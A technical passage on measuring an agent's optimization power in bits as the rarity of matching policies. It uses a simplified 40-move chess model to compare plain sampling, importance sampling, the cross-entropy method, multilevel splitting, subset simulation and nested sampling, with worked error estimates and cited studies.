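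A policy plays many different games if it faces varied opponents, or one opponent that varies its play. If the player under test loses none of them, a policy must also lose none to count as good, so it needs a sound move in every position those games reach. Each distinct position adds 3.54 bits. A thousand 40-move games with no shared positions contain 40,000 positions, so the score is about 142,000 bits.

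Real games share at least the opening position, and a shared position counts only once. If all thousand games pass through the same five positions before they separate, there are 35,005 distinct positions and the score is about 124,000 bits. A less consistent player, who holds 900 of a thousand separate games, also scores a little lower, at about 127,000 bits. Letting a good policy fail in any 100 games, rather than a fixed 100, lowers the score by only 464 bits.

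In the model, the random player holds each game with probability 2^−142, so the average fraction of games it holds is 2^−142 whether it plays one game or a thousand. But the share of policies that hold all thousand games is far smaller, at 2^−142,000.

The difference remains large when random play does reasonably well. Suppose a field consists of a thousand equally likely games with no shared positions, and a random policy wins each with probability one half. A player who wins 60 per cent of the games seems only slightly better than the random player, who wins 50 per cent on average. But only about one policy in 7 billion wins at least that many, so the score is 33 bits. Such policies are rare because each policy's result is an average over a thousand separate games, which puts almost all policies close to 50 per cent.

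An evaluator who lets a bot choose new random moves in every game therefore measures the average success of random behaviour instead of the share of policies that reach a given success rate. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) reports such an average for a set of computer environments. An agent that chose at random among six actions at every step reached the goal with an average probability of 0.399 across 43 planning tasks, based on about 50 attempts in each environment. Plain sampling is adequate for estimating this average. Estimates of how random and perfect play would rate on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, also concern average results, so they cannot be read directly as a score in bits.

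### Where random guessing works

Sampling whole policies at random works on some simpler tasks. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, used it to find out how hard five standard control tasks are for learning programs. The tasks included balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) and driving a weak car out of a valley (MountainCar). For each task they tried three small neural networks. The first connected its inputs directly to its outputs, the second had one intermediate layer of four units, and the third had two such layers. They drew every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and used the network as the controller without training it.

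They drew 10,000 networks for each design and task, and averaged each network's results over 20 attempts. The experiment took less than 20 hours on one 32-core machine. They judged success by each task's "solved score", taken from public leaderboards. The table compares that score with the best network's score, and gives the number of bits calculated from how many networks reached it.

| Task | Solved score | Best random network | Bits for reaching the solved score |
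|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 | about 5 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 96.1 | about 10 to 13 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 | at least 11.7 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 | at least 11.7 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 | at least 11.7 |

More than 3 per cent of the networks without intermediate layers solved CartPole. That is over 300 networks, enough to estimate the score to within about 0.1 bits. Oller and colleagues concluded that the task is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated learning algorithms. MountainCarContinuous, in which the car's force varies smoothly, is near the limit of what 10,000 draws can measure. Between one and about ten networks with two intermediate layers reached the target. No network reached the target on the other three tasks, so all three get the same lower bound, even though the best Pendulum network was much further from its target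 than the best MountainCar network.

The choice of baseline mattered here too. Replacing the normal distribution with a uniform one made hardly any difference, but adding a bias input (a constant signal to each unit) did. With bias inputs, none of the 10,000 networks with two intermediate layers reached a score of 90 on MountainCarContinuous.

Random guessing can work on much harder tasks when the baseline already contains skill. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to the weights of trained language models and measured "solution density", the probability that a change improves a model's result on a task by at least a given margin. This is a tail probability, with the changed models as the base distribution. It was higher for larger models. Selecting the best models from 5,000 random changes and letting them vote gave results competitive with standard training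 methods, although part of the gain came from better answer formatting. A follow-up, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), found improved versions of 12 out of 18 models on a set of school mathematics problems, and on average one random change in five gave an improvement.

One in five is only 2.3 bits, but it measures how rare improvements are among models close to a trained one. Gan and Isola note that the chance of guessing a trained model's weights from scratch must be astronomically small.

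### When plain sampling is enough

Plain sampling works only if the score to be measured is low enough for the largest number of draws, N, that the evaluator can run. Estimating p to within 10 per cent takes about 100 hits, so the score must not exceed log2(N/100). The limit is 3.3 bits for 1,000 draws, 13.3 bits for a million and 23.3 bits for a billion. If an error of about half a bit is acceptable, ten hits are enough and each limit rises by 3.3 bits.

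When the score is unknown, the evaluator can start with a trial run of 1,000 policies, which takes little compute. If it produces a few hits, the evaluator can use them to make a rough estimate of p and work out how many more draws to make. If it produces none, the evaluator can keep doubling the sample, but each doubling raises the lower bound by only one bit. Once the likely score is well above the limit for the largest sample the evaluator can run, the evaluator needs another method.

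A random policy can also count as a hit through luck. Suppose that a typical random policy wins half its games against the field and the player under test wins three quarters. In a trial of 20 games, a typical policy wins 15 or more about 2 per cent of the time. Even if only one policy in a million truly matches the player, the estimated score will be about 5.6 bits instead of 20. The evaluator should therefore retest every apparent hit in a new and much longer set of games, because a policy that wins half its games has practically no chance of winning 150 out of 200.

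## Sampling with a stronger player and correcting for it

Random policies almost never hold the position in chess, but a strong player's policies often do. An evaluator can draw policies from a strong player and correct for the bias towards good policies when computing the score. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. For chess, levin suggested using it when a better optimizer than the agent is available.

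The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a *proposal distribution*, which tilts the random choice of moves towards good ones.
2. Draw a policy from the proposal and note how likely the proposal was to pick each of its moves.
3. Test whether the policy does at least as well as the agent against the stated opponents.
4. If it does, record its *importance weight*, which is its probability under the base distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. If it doesn't, record zero.
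5. Repeat this N times and average the N records, including the zeros. The average is the estimate of p.

In chess, the importance weight is a product with one factor for each position in which the policy moved. If a position has 35 legal moves, the base distribution picks each with probability 1/35. If the proposal picked its move with probability 0.3, the factor is (1/35)/0.3, or 0.095. Positions that never arise in the test have no factor, because the evaluator can let the base distribution choose the moves there. Over thousands of positions the product becomes too small for a computer to store, so adding the logarithms of the factors is safer.

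### Why the correction works

Let f(x) be the probability of policy x under the base distribution, g(x) its probability under the proposal, and A the good set. The average record is then

Σ g(x) · f(x)/g(x) = Σ f(x) = p,

where both sums run over the policies in A. The proposal cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased. But g(x) can only cancel if it is above zero. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, therefore require the proposal to give some probability to every good choice that the base distribution could make. Any good policy that the proposal can never draw drops out of the sum, which makes p too small and the score too high. Leaving out bad policies does no harm, since they would only add zeros.

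The ideal proposal is the base distribution restricted to the good set, with g(x) = f(x)/p for good policies and zero for all others. Every draw then succeeds and has weight p, so a single draw gives p exactly. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because computing its probabilities requires knowing p, but it is still a useful target. In the 40-move chess model, the ideal proposal is a player that always picks one of the three sound moves, with equal probability.

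### Trying it on the 40-move model

Suppose a proposal gives each of the three sound moves a probability of 30 per cent and splits the remaining 10 per cent among the other 32 moves. It holds the position for all 40 moves with probability 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent, so about 148 of 10,000 games succeed. Each successful game has the same weight, (1/10.5)^40, or about 1.4 × 10^−41. The average over all 10,000 games is 2.1 × 10^−43, or 142 bits, which is the correct score.

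Since the weights are equal, the only uncertainty is in the number of successes, which typically varies by about 12, or 8 per cent. This gives an error of 0.12 bits. Plain sampling would need about 5 × 10^44 policies for similar accuracy. Sampling with the stronger player needs far fewer because the weight accounts for 135.7 bits of the score, and the evaluator can calculate it exactly from the move probabilities. The games are needed only to estimate the success rate, which accounts for the other 6.1 bits.

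Suppose the proposal never plays one of the three sound moves and plays each of the other two 45 per cent of the time. It still holds in 1.5 per cent of games, so 10,000 games still produce about 148 successes with equal weights. But each weight is now (1/15.75)^40, which raises the estimated score from 142 bits to 165, while the apparent error stays at 0.12 bits.

Only (2/3)^40 of the good policies, about one in 11 million, avoid the third move in all 40 positions. The calculation measures the share of those policies correctly but leaves out all the others. Playing more games doesn't fix this, because the average converges on the wrong number. If the stronger player missed one of three sound moves in just one position, the error would add only 0.58 bits to the estimate.

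Importance sampling can also overestimate p by chance, but rarely by much. The records are never negative and average at most p, so by Markov's inequality the estimate has at most one chance in k of reaching k times p. The chance that a run understates the score by 10 bits or more is therefore at most 1 in 1,024. The result is thus a fairly reliable upper bound on the score, even if the proposal misses many good policies, whereas a run of failures in plain sampling gives a lower bound.

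### How many draws it takes

A proposal that can reach every good policy may still reach some of them so rarely that no feasible sample contains one. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many draws are enough. Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the ideal proposal with the actual one:

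D = average of log2 [ f(x) / (p · g(x)) ],

where the average is over good policies, in the proportions in which the base distribution would draw them. The ratio inside the brackets is the number of times more often the ideal proposal would draw the policy. The number of draws required is roughly 2^D (or exp(D), if D uses natural logarithms).

The theorem requires the logarithm of this ratio to be fairly close to its average for most good policies. The estimate is then likely to be close to p if the sample is much larger than 2^D, and well below p if the sample is much smaller. Beh and colleagues have since shown that, as the problem grows, the estimate converges if and only if the ratio for a typical good policy becomes negligible compared with the number of draws. If the proposal draws some kind of policy a million times less often than it should, a sample of a thousand will probably contain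 none.

Plain sampling is the special case where the proposal is the base distribution. The ratio is then 1/p for every good policy, so D equals the score and plain sampling needs about 2^score draws. A proposal helps if its D is smaller than the score. For the proposal that gives each sound move a 30 per cent probability, D is 6.1 bits. The required sample is therefore a multiple of 2^6.1, or about 68, and 10 per cent accuracy takes about 100 times that, or 6,800 draws.

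Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the chance of getting at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 1.5 × 10^−17, or 56 bits. If the evaluator instead tosses a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and weights the results, D is 2.4 bits, and 1,000 repetitions are enough to measure the score to within about 0.1 bits. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the probability as about 7 × 10^−46 and the required sample as about 10^28, but summing the binomial terms does not support either figure.

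Evaluators more often judge a proposal by the variance of its estimate, but this can lead them to take far more draws than they need. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that a few rare but enormous weights can dominate the variance, and even make it infinite while the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays finite. The divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, so outliers affect it less. In *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, Sanz-Alonso (2016) derived minimum sample sizes from several measures of distance between distributions and found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives sharper bounds than some common alternatives.

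If the score is low enough for plain sampling, switching to a stronger player may not be worthwhile. Beh and colleagues conjecture that, once there are enough draws for both methods to work, plain sampling may converge faster than a proposal that looks far better in theory, because plain sampling has no extreme weights.

### What happens in long games

In the chess model, each move adds the same amount to D, so every extra move multiplies the required number of draws. The table shows 2^D for three proposals. Each plays a sound move 90 per cent of the time, but they split that probability differently among the three sound moves.

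| Moves per game | Score (bits) | 30%, 30%, 30% | 60%, 20%, 10% | 44.5%, 44.5%, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 3 | 43 | 17,000 |
| 20 | 71 | 8 | 1,800 | 3 × 10^8 |
| 40 | 142 | 68 | 3 × 10^6 | 9 × 10^16 |
| 80 | 284 | 4,600 | 10^13 | 8 × 10^33 |

All three players are equally strong and succeed equally often in 40-move games, but the third still needs about 10^15 times as many samples as the first. Beh and colleagues prove more generally that many successes do not guarantee an accurate estimate.

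A budget of a billion draws allows a total D of about 30 bits. Over 40 moves, that is 0.75 bits per move, which the first two proposals achieve. If the player under test never loses in a thousand games against a varied field, and the games share no positions, the 30 bits must cover 40,000 positions, or 0.00075 bits each. A proposal that errs in one position out of ten uses 0.15 bits per position even if it divides the rest evenly. Importance sampling therefore suits a single deterministic opponent much better than a field that the proposal must beat in every game.

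Length is a problem only when errors accumulate. The computer scientist Donald Knuth used the same technique to count the paths that cross a 10 × 10 grid from corner to corner without visiting any point twice. He built random paths one step at a time and weighted each path by how unlikely its steps were. According to Chatterjee and Diaconis, the running estimates fluctuated wildly, but his estimate of about 1.6 × 10^24 paths was surprisingly close to a later exact count.

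### What effective sample size reveals

The usual warning sign of a poor proposal is a low *effective sample size*:

ESS = (w1 + … + wN)² / (w1² + … + wN²),

where w1 to wN are the weights. It equals N if all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 if one weight dominates. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares this to an opinion poll, in which each person's vote should carry about the same weight. According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), a small ESS is a warning that the sample may need to be larger.

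Take, for example, the proposal that plays the third sound move 1 per cent of the time. In a typical run of 10,000 games, about 95 of the 148 successful games never use that move, 43 use it once, nine use it twice and one uses it three times. Each use multiplies a game's weight by 44.5, so the game that uses it three times accounts for about four fifths of the total weight. The score comes out near 155 bits, which is 13 bits too high, but the evaluator can see that something is wrong because the ESS of the successful games is only about 1.5.

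When the proposal never plays the third move, the estimate is off by 23 bits even though the ESS is 148, the highest possible value for that number of successes. Raising the probability of a missing move from 0 to 1 per cent makes the problem visible, though the estimate is still inaccurate.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) describes further problems with the formula. It doesn't take into account the quantity being estimated. If an evaluator draws 10,000 policies from the base distribution, every weight is 1 and the ESS is 10,000, even if none of the policies is good. One remedy, which follows from a more general version of the formula that Elvira and colleagues propose, is to set the weights of failed policies to zero before applying the formula. The ESS also never drops below 1, even when the estimate has infinite variance, and it equals N for N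 equally weighted copies of the same policy.

Estimating the variance from the sample isn't a safe alternative. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, whatever the problem, even though some problems need far larger samples. They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs and accepting the sample if the average is below about 1 per cent. On Knuth's grid, the average was above 20 per cent with 1,000 paths and tiny with 100,000.

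They also give a case in which their own check fails. Suppose the proposal is uniform over a million points, while the target distribution puts half of its probability on one of them. Until the sample includes that point, all the weights are equal and the sample passes the check. The missing chess move is an extreme version of this. No statistic computed only from the proposal's draws can detect good policies missing from those draws. An evaluator can look for gaps by taking good games from elsewhere, such as human play or another engine, and calculating how likely the proposal was to produce them.

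### Building a proposal

One way to build a proposal is to randomize a strong chess engine. The engine rates each legal move, and the evaluator picks moves with probabilities that rise with the rating, commonly in proportion to exp(v/T), where v is the rating and a higher "temperature" T makes the choice more random. If the engine rates the three sound moves half a pawn apart, T is also half a pawn, and the other moves share 10 per cent of the probability, the sound moves get about 60, 22 and 8 per cent. These probabilities are close to those of the middle proposal in the table, which needs millions of draws for a 40-move game. It would be better to treat all moves within some margin of the best as equally sound and pick evenly among them, as the ideal proposal does.

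Mixing engine moves with random moves gives every legal move some probability, but it can be inefficient. Suppose the engine always plays the same sound move, and the evaluator replaces it with a random legal move 10 per cent of the time. Each of the other two sound moves then has a probability of only 0.3 per cent, and D is 164 bits over 40 moves, more than the 142 bits for plain sampling. Even the best ratio, with about 69 per cent random moves, only reduces D to 109 bits. The engine therefore has to vary its choice among sound moves first, and random moves can then serve as a safeguard.

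Several engines that favor different moves can cover more of the good set than one. Suppose three engines each favor a different sound move in every position. If the evaluator picks an engine at random before every move, the mixture chooses evenly among the three moves. If the evaluator instead picks one engine for the whole game, the mixture covers only three of the 3^40 sound sequences. In either case, the weight should use the policy's probability under the whole mixture, not under the engine that produced it. Elvira and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this always performs better.

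The *cross-entropy method* adjusts a proposal automatically. de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, present it as a general approach to both optimization and rare events. Its steps are as follows:

1. Choose a family of proposals with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network that outputs move probabilities, and start from the base distribution.
2. Draw a few thousand policies from the current proposal and test them.
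3. Find the standard that the best few per cent of them meet. If it is higher than the agent's, use the agent's standard instead.
4. Change the parameters to make the policies that meet this standard as probable as possible, counting each in proportion to its importance weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the standard reaches the agent's. Then fix the proposal, draw a new sample and estimate p from that.

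*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), which applies the method to self-driving cars, usually keeps between 1 and 20 per cent of the draws in step 3. Step 4 minimizes the divergence between the base distribution, restricted to the policies that meet the current standard, and the new proposal. In the last round this divergence is D, so the method directly targets the number that determines how many samples are needed. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) describes a version that collects an approximate sample of good choices with a random walk, then fits the proposal to it.

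In chess, the tests need a graded result, such as the number of moves survived, because a plain "held" or "lost" would leave nothing to rank in the first round. In the 40-move model, 8.6 per cent of random policies survive the first move, so an evaluator who keeps the best 5 per cent would set the first standard at one move. Each later round could raise the standard by about one move. The parameters would have to apply to many positions at once, because ten sound moves can lead to 3^10, or 59,049, different positions.

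The method can also cause the missing-move problem itself. If it keeps 100 policies and a sound move is no more common among them than in random play, there is a 5.5 per cent chance that none of them uses it. A proposal with a separate probability for each move would then set that move's probability to zero and never sample it again. Giving every legal move a minimum probability prevents this.

### Does the measurer have to be as strong as the agent?

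levin thought that importance sampling fits the intuition that only someone about as smart as the agent, or smarter, can measure its intelligence. There is some truth in this, because a proposal that hardly ever meets the agent's standard is no better than random play. But it doesn't have to win as often as the agent. In the chess model, a proposal that divides 70 per cent of its probability evenly among the sound moves loses all but one game in 1.6 million. About 160 million games would still yield 100 successes, enough to measure a player that never loses to within about 0.14 bits.

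A strong player can also be a bad proposal. A perfect player that always picks the same sound move in a given position never loses, but using it as the proposal gives every game a weight of (1/35)^40. The estimated score is then 205 bits instead of 142, and it is the same in every run.

A better optimizer can even be a worse proposal than a random policy. In the earlier example of a thousand separate games, where a random policy wins half on average, an agent that wins 600 scores 33 bits. Almost all the policies in its good set win only slightly more than 600 games, because better ones are much rarer. For a proposal that wins each game with probability 0.6 and otherwise plays like a random policy, D is only 2.6 bits. If the proposal wins with probability 0.9, every draw meets the standard, but D rises to about 447 bits, because the proposal almost never produces the mediocre policies that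 make up most of the good set. The evaluator would do far better to weaken the engine until it meets the agent's standard about half the time.

Beh and colleagues show that, for bell-shaped distributions, small errors in the proposal increase the required sample more as the target gets rarer. They consider a good set beyond a distant flat boundary and proposals that shift the bell curve towards it. Their formula implies that a shift 20 degrees away from the right direction, with the spread unchanged, multiplies the required sample by about 4 for a 20-bit target and about 70,000 for a 142-bit target.

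The evaluator therefore needs a player that often meets the agent's standard and varies its play in roughly the way that successful random policies would. Levin's proposal can work even if the agent is the strongest player available, because a randomized version of the agent can serve as the proposal distribution, but the agent's blind spots would then inflate its score. The evaluator can try several proposal distributions and keep the lowest score, since large underestimates are very unlikely. With ten distributions, the chance that any of them understates the score by 10 bits or more is below 1 per cent. Staged sampling avoids the need for a strong player at the start.

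### Random networks as good as a trained one

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, applied importance sampling to a much rarer target. They estimated the probability that random weights, drawn from the distribution used to start training, would produce a network that behaves almost exactly like a given trained one. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimate was 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits, which is nearly 40 bits per weight.

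They treated the trained network as an anchor and measured the region around it in which behaviour hardly changes. A network is in the region only if its predictions differ from the anchor's by less than 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) of Kullback–Leibler divergence on average, and every network on the straight line between the two also meets this limit. They picked a random direction from the anchor, searched for the distance at which the behaviour changed too much, and repeated this for up to 1,000 directions. They used these distances to estimate the region's size under the starting distribution.

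The weights in this calculation are extremely unequal. In n dimensions, each direction's contribution to the volume grows with the nth power of the distance it reaches. If one direction reaches 1 per cent further than another in 31 million dimensions, its contribution is about 10^134,000 times as large. Even for a network with 4,810 parameters, the estimate from 3,000 directions was almost equal to the largest single contribution. Scherlis and Belrose note that the simple version of their estimator is unbiased but almost certain to be too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

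To reduce the problem, they favored directions in which the region extends furthest and corrected for this bias. They identified these directions using Adam, a common training algorithm that records how strongly each weight affects the error. This gave larger and less variable estimates than uniformly random directions. Since overestimating the size by a large factor is very unlikely, they took the largest estimate as the most accurate, just as a chess evaluator could keep the lowest score. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true size.

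The 1.2 billion bits are therefore best read as an upper bound on how rare such networks are. Even an exact measurement of the region would miss most of the networks that count as good when measuring optimization power. Renumbering the units in a layer produces a network with different weights but identical behaviour, and that network may lie far from the anchor. A layer of 512 units has about 2^3,875 such arrangements, although 3,875 bits is negligible next to 1.2 billion. The region also excludes networks that perform at least as well as the anchor but make different predictions. Scherlis and Belrose also discuss regions defined by low error, but they chose regions defined by similarity to the anchor because these are more compact and easier to handle.

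In the 40-move chess model, the same choice would mean counting only the policies that play exactly like one particular player. That gives 205 bits, while counting every policy that holds the position gives 142. Nobody knows how large the corresponding gap is for Pythia.

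## Approaching the good set in stages

Importance sampling needs a player that meets the agent's standard fairly often, but *splitting* can start from random play. The evaluator sets a series of levels, each somewhat harder than the last. At each level, the evaluator keeps the samples that pass, copies them, varies the copies and tests them against the next level.

Let A1, A2, …, Am be the sets of policies that meet each level. If every set contains the next one and the last is the good set, then

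p = P(A1) × P(A2 | A1) × … × P(Am | Am−1).

Each factor after the first is the share of policies meeting one level that also meet the next. Ten factors of 1/10 multiply to a tail probability of one in ten billion, but a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each factor. The score in bits is a sum with one term per level.

The method comes from nuclear physics, where Kahn and Harris described it in 1951 for simulations of particles passing through matter. Whenever a particle entered a more important region, they split it into two copies, each with half the original weight, and followed the copies separately. Splitting makes successes more common, but the lower weights cancel this out, so the estimate remains unbiased.

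*Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) shows that if a sample passes the next level with probability r, the best number of copies to make is about 1/r, so that on average one gets through. Suppose r is 1/10 and there are 40 levels. With 12 copies each time, the number of samples grows about 1,500-fold, while with eight it shrinks by a factor of about 7,500. An evaluator can avoid both problems by making just enough copies at each level to bring the total back to a fixed number.

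### The chess model in 40 levels

In the 40-move chess model, level i can be the set of games that still hold after i moves. The evaluator starts 1,000 games and picks one random move in each. About 86 of them still hold, since 3 of the 35 moves are sound. The evaluator drops the rest, copies each remaining game about 12 times to get back to 1,000, and picks a random second move in each. Completing all 40 levels this way takes 40,000 random moves.

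The estimate of p is the product of the 40 pass rates. The number of survivors at each level typically differs from 86 by about 9, or 10 per cent, which adds an error of 0.15 bits to the score. The squares of independent errors add, so the total error is 0.15 × √40, or about 0.9 bits, on a score of 142 bits. The estimated score is also about 0.3 bits too high on average, because logarithms give slightly more weight to low pass rates. Plain sampling would need about 10^43 policies for the same accuracy.

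Splitting handles long tasks much better than importance sampling. Suppose a policy must hold a thousand games that share no positions, which makes 40,000 levels and a score of about 142,000 bits. Splitting with a million partial games per level, or 40 billion moves in all, would give an error of only 0.9 bits. Importance sampling with a proposal distribution that plays an unsound move in one position out of ten would need about 2^6,080 draws.

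The model makes two things easier than they are in real chess. First, it assumes that the evaluator can tell whether a position still holds, which nobody knows for most real positions. An engine's evaluation can be used instead, but if the engine wrongly judges that some positions no longer hold, the evaluator will discard good policies and the score will be too high.

The model also gives every surviving game the same chance of surviving the next move. In real games, some survivors have solid positions and others are close to losing, and copies of a game share its prospects. In the model, the games that survive all 40 levels descend from only about five of the 86 that survived the first. If positions differ a lot, the result depends on which five those happen to be, and the true error is larger than 0.9 bits.

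### Varying finished policies

Copies of an unfinished game soon differ because each continues with its own random moves. A copy of a finished policy would get the same result as the original, because the policy already has a move for every position. The evaluator therefore has to change the copy without letting its result fall below the current level.

Au and Beck introduced a method for doing this, *subset simulation*, in 2001 to estimate how likely engineered structures are to fail. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to the much older splitting technique. According to *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities* (Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber, 2011), specialists in rare events overlooked Au and Beck's work because the pair did not connect it to splitting.

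The changes take the form of a random walk, known as Markov chain Monte Carlo. For uniformly random policies, it works as follows:

1. Copy a policy that meets the current level.
2. Pick a few of the positions that arise in its games and draw a new legal move for each from the base distribution.
3. Score the changed policy. If it still meets the level, keep the change, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat until the copy has little in common with the original.

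To keep the walk fair, step 2 must be as likely to undo a change as to make it. The simplest way is to pick from a fixed list of positions, although many of the changes will then have no effect. A fair walk does not favor any of the policies that meet the level, so if the copies start out distributed like random policies from that set, they stay that way. But they resemble their parents for a while, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) identifies these dependent samples as the method's drawback.

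The evaluator can set the levels during the run, as in the cross-entropy method, by making each new level the standard that a fixed share of the current samples meets. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for this share. Each step becomes a rare-event problem again if the levels are too far apart, as *Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation* (2014) explains, and the run needs too many levels if they are too close together.

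A short calculation supports the recommended range. If the evaluator draws new samples at every level and the total number of samples is fixed, the squared error is proportional to

(1 − r) / (r (ln r)²),

where r is the share that passes. This is smallest near r = 0.2. It is 10 per cent larger at r = 0.1 and about three times as large at r = 0.01 or r = 0.8.

### Discarding one policy at a time

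Guyader and colleagues take the opposite approach and raise the level by the smallest possible step. They start with N random samples and discard only the worst one. Its result becomes the new level. To replace it, they copy one of the others at random and vary the copy, accepting only changes that keep it above the new level. They repeat this until even the worst sample meets the required standard. If this takes M discards, the estimate is

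p ≈ (1 − 1/N)^M.

The physicist John Skilling had already proposed a very similar method, called *nested sampling*, for Bayesian statistics. *Nested Sampling for General Bayesian Computation* (Skilling, 2006) explains how it estimates the relationship between likelihood (how well a hypothesis fits the data) and prior mass (the share of the initial probability). To score a chess player, the evaluator replaces the likelihood with the probability of winning and the prior mass with the share of the base distribution. Nested sampling suits optimization power well because it uses only the order of the samples, not the size of the differences between them.

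The error follows from the earlier comparison with light bulbs that do not age. In that comparison, a random policy's lifetime is the negative natural logarithm of its tail probability. Discarding the worst of N policies and replacing it with a better one is like replacing the first of N bulbs to fail. Since a working bulb is always as good as new, failures occur at an average rate of N per unit of time. The run ends at time ln(1/p), so the number of discards follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p).

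The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean. Each discard adds about 1/N to the estimate of ln(1/p), and dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits:

error in bits = √(ln(1/p)/N) / ln 2.

For a score of 142 bits, ln(1/p) is about 98. With N = 1,000, the run takes about 98,000 discards and the error is 0.45 bits. With the same number of draws, the 40 fixed levels would give an error of about 0.6 bits. The error grows only with the square root of the score, so doubling the score to 284 bits would raise the error to 0.64 bits and double the number of discards.

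Guyader and colleagues tested the method on a detector of digital watermarks, which are hidden marks in a file that identify its owner. They estimated how often the detector would find a mark in a file that had none. For their test case, a formula gives this probability as 4.7 × 10^−11, or 34.3 bits. They ran the method 100 times for each of several sample sizes, with 20 steps of the random walk for each replacement. The spread of the results closely matched the theory, even with ten samples. With 100 samples, a run takes about 2,400 discards and 48,000 evaluations of the detector, and the error is 0.7 bits. Plain sampling would need about 21 billion draws on average to get one hit.

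The error formula assumes an ideal version of the method, in which every replacement is an independent draw from all the policies above the current level, in the proportions of the base distribution. It also assumes that no two policies tie and that the evaluator knows each policy's result exactly. Guyader and colleagues acknowledge that perfect replacement is impossible in practice and that their detector was an extremely regular case. Chess policies can break all of these assumptions.

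### When the result is only a win or a loss

Against one deterministic opponent, a policy either succeeds or fails. Nearly all random policies fail and get the same score, so discarding the worst doesn't steer the search toward better ones. *Nested Sampling Methods* (2021) describes such plateaus in the score as extreme phase transitions and compares the sudden change in volume to water turning to steam. The evaluator can easily spot the problem because the level stops rising while most of the sample has the same score.

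Breaking ties with a random number makes the discards count correctly again, but doesn't help find better policies. If one policy in ten billion beats the plateau, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, so the method is no better than plain sampling.

As with the cross-entropy method, the evaluator needs a graded result. Besides the number of moves survived, this could be an engine's evaluation of the final position or the number of points scored against a series of increasingly strong opponents. Every level must include the whole good set. If a level requires a policy not to be behind in material after 20 moves, it excludes every policy that wins by sacrificing a queen on move 15. The estimate of p then omits those policies, which makes the score too high. An evaluator can test for this by checking whether known good games would have passed every level.

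### When small changes can't reach every good policy

Suppose a chess policy has held for 20 moves against a deterministic opponent, and the random walk replaces its first move with another sound one. The next 19 positions will all be new, and the policy's moves there are still random. The probability that it holds all 19 is (3/35)^19, or about 5 × 10^−21. So the walk will almost never accept a new first move, and the final sample will contain only openings that survived from the early levels.

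Low acceptance rates are one sign of this problem. Guyader and colleagues suggest making smaller changes if the walk accepts fewer than about 20 per cent of them, which in chess means changing fewer positions at a time. But a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the walk reaches everything, since the accepted changes may affect only the last few moves. A better test is to run the whole procedure several times from new random policies. If the scores differ by much more than the error formula predicts, or each run ends with a different opening, the runs are missing parts of the good set.

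The evaluator can use larger samples and combine the runs by averaging their estimates of p, not their scores. Suppose nine runs give 160 bits and one gives 140. The average p corresponds to about 143 bits, while the average score is 158. The 143-bit figure is more credible because splitting with fixed levels gives an unbiased estimate of p, as Glasserman and colleagues show. This means that, as with importance sampling, a run may greatly underestimate p but is very unlikely to overestimate it by a large factor.

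Another remedy, *parallel tempering*, runs several random walks at once, some with a strict standard and others with a loose one, and lets them exchange samples. A sample stuck in one good region can move to a looser walk, reach a different region and then return to the strict walk. Pinn and Wieczerkowski (1998), in *Number of Magic Squares From Parallel Tempering Monte Carlo*, found that it helped greatly with a problem whose solutions lie far apart.

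### When lucky policies pass

Lucky results can distort estimates from staged methods as well as from plain sampling. Suppose every policy wins half its games and the evaluator scores each one on a 100-game match. Chance alone produces 75 wins or more about 3 times in 10 million. An ideal staged method would therefore give an estimate of 22 bits for matching a player that wins 75 per cent of its games, although no policy plays that well.

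In practice, the run would probably get stuck before that. Each changed policy plays a new match and has to be about as lucky as its parent to stay above the level, so the acceptance rate falls towards zero and the sample fills with copies of a few lucky policies. If the evaluator retests the survivors on new games and their results drop, the levels have been selecting for luck.

The evaluator can stop the results from fluctuating by giving every policy the same games, with the same openings and the same random numbers for the opponents. The match must also be long enough that weak policies rarely score well by luck. For a policy that wins half its games on average, the probability of winning three quarters of a match halves with roughly every five games added, or 0.19 bits per game. A match needs about 750 games to make such luck as rare as a 142-bit level of skill. Short matches are therefore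 adequate only for the early levels, and the number of games per policy should increase with the score.

### Estimating the whole range of results

Splitting gives the score for one standard at a time, although its intermediate levels also provide scores for weaker players. *Multicanonical sampling*, a method from statistical physics, instead estimates how common each possible result is. An evaluator can then calculate any player's score from the total share of results at least as good as that player's.

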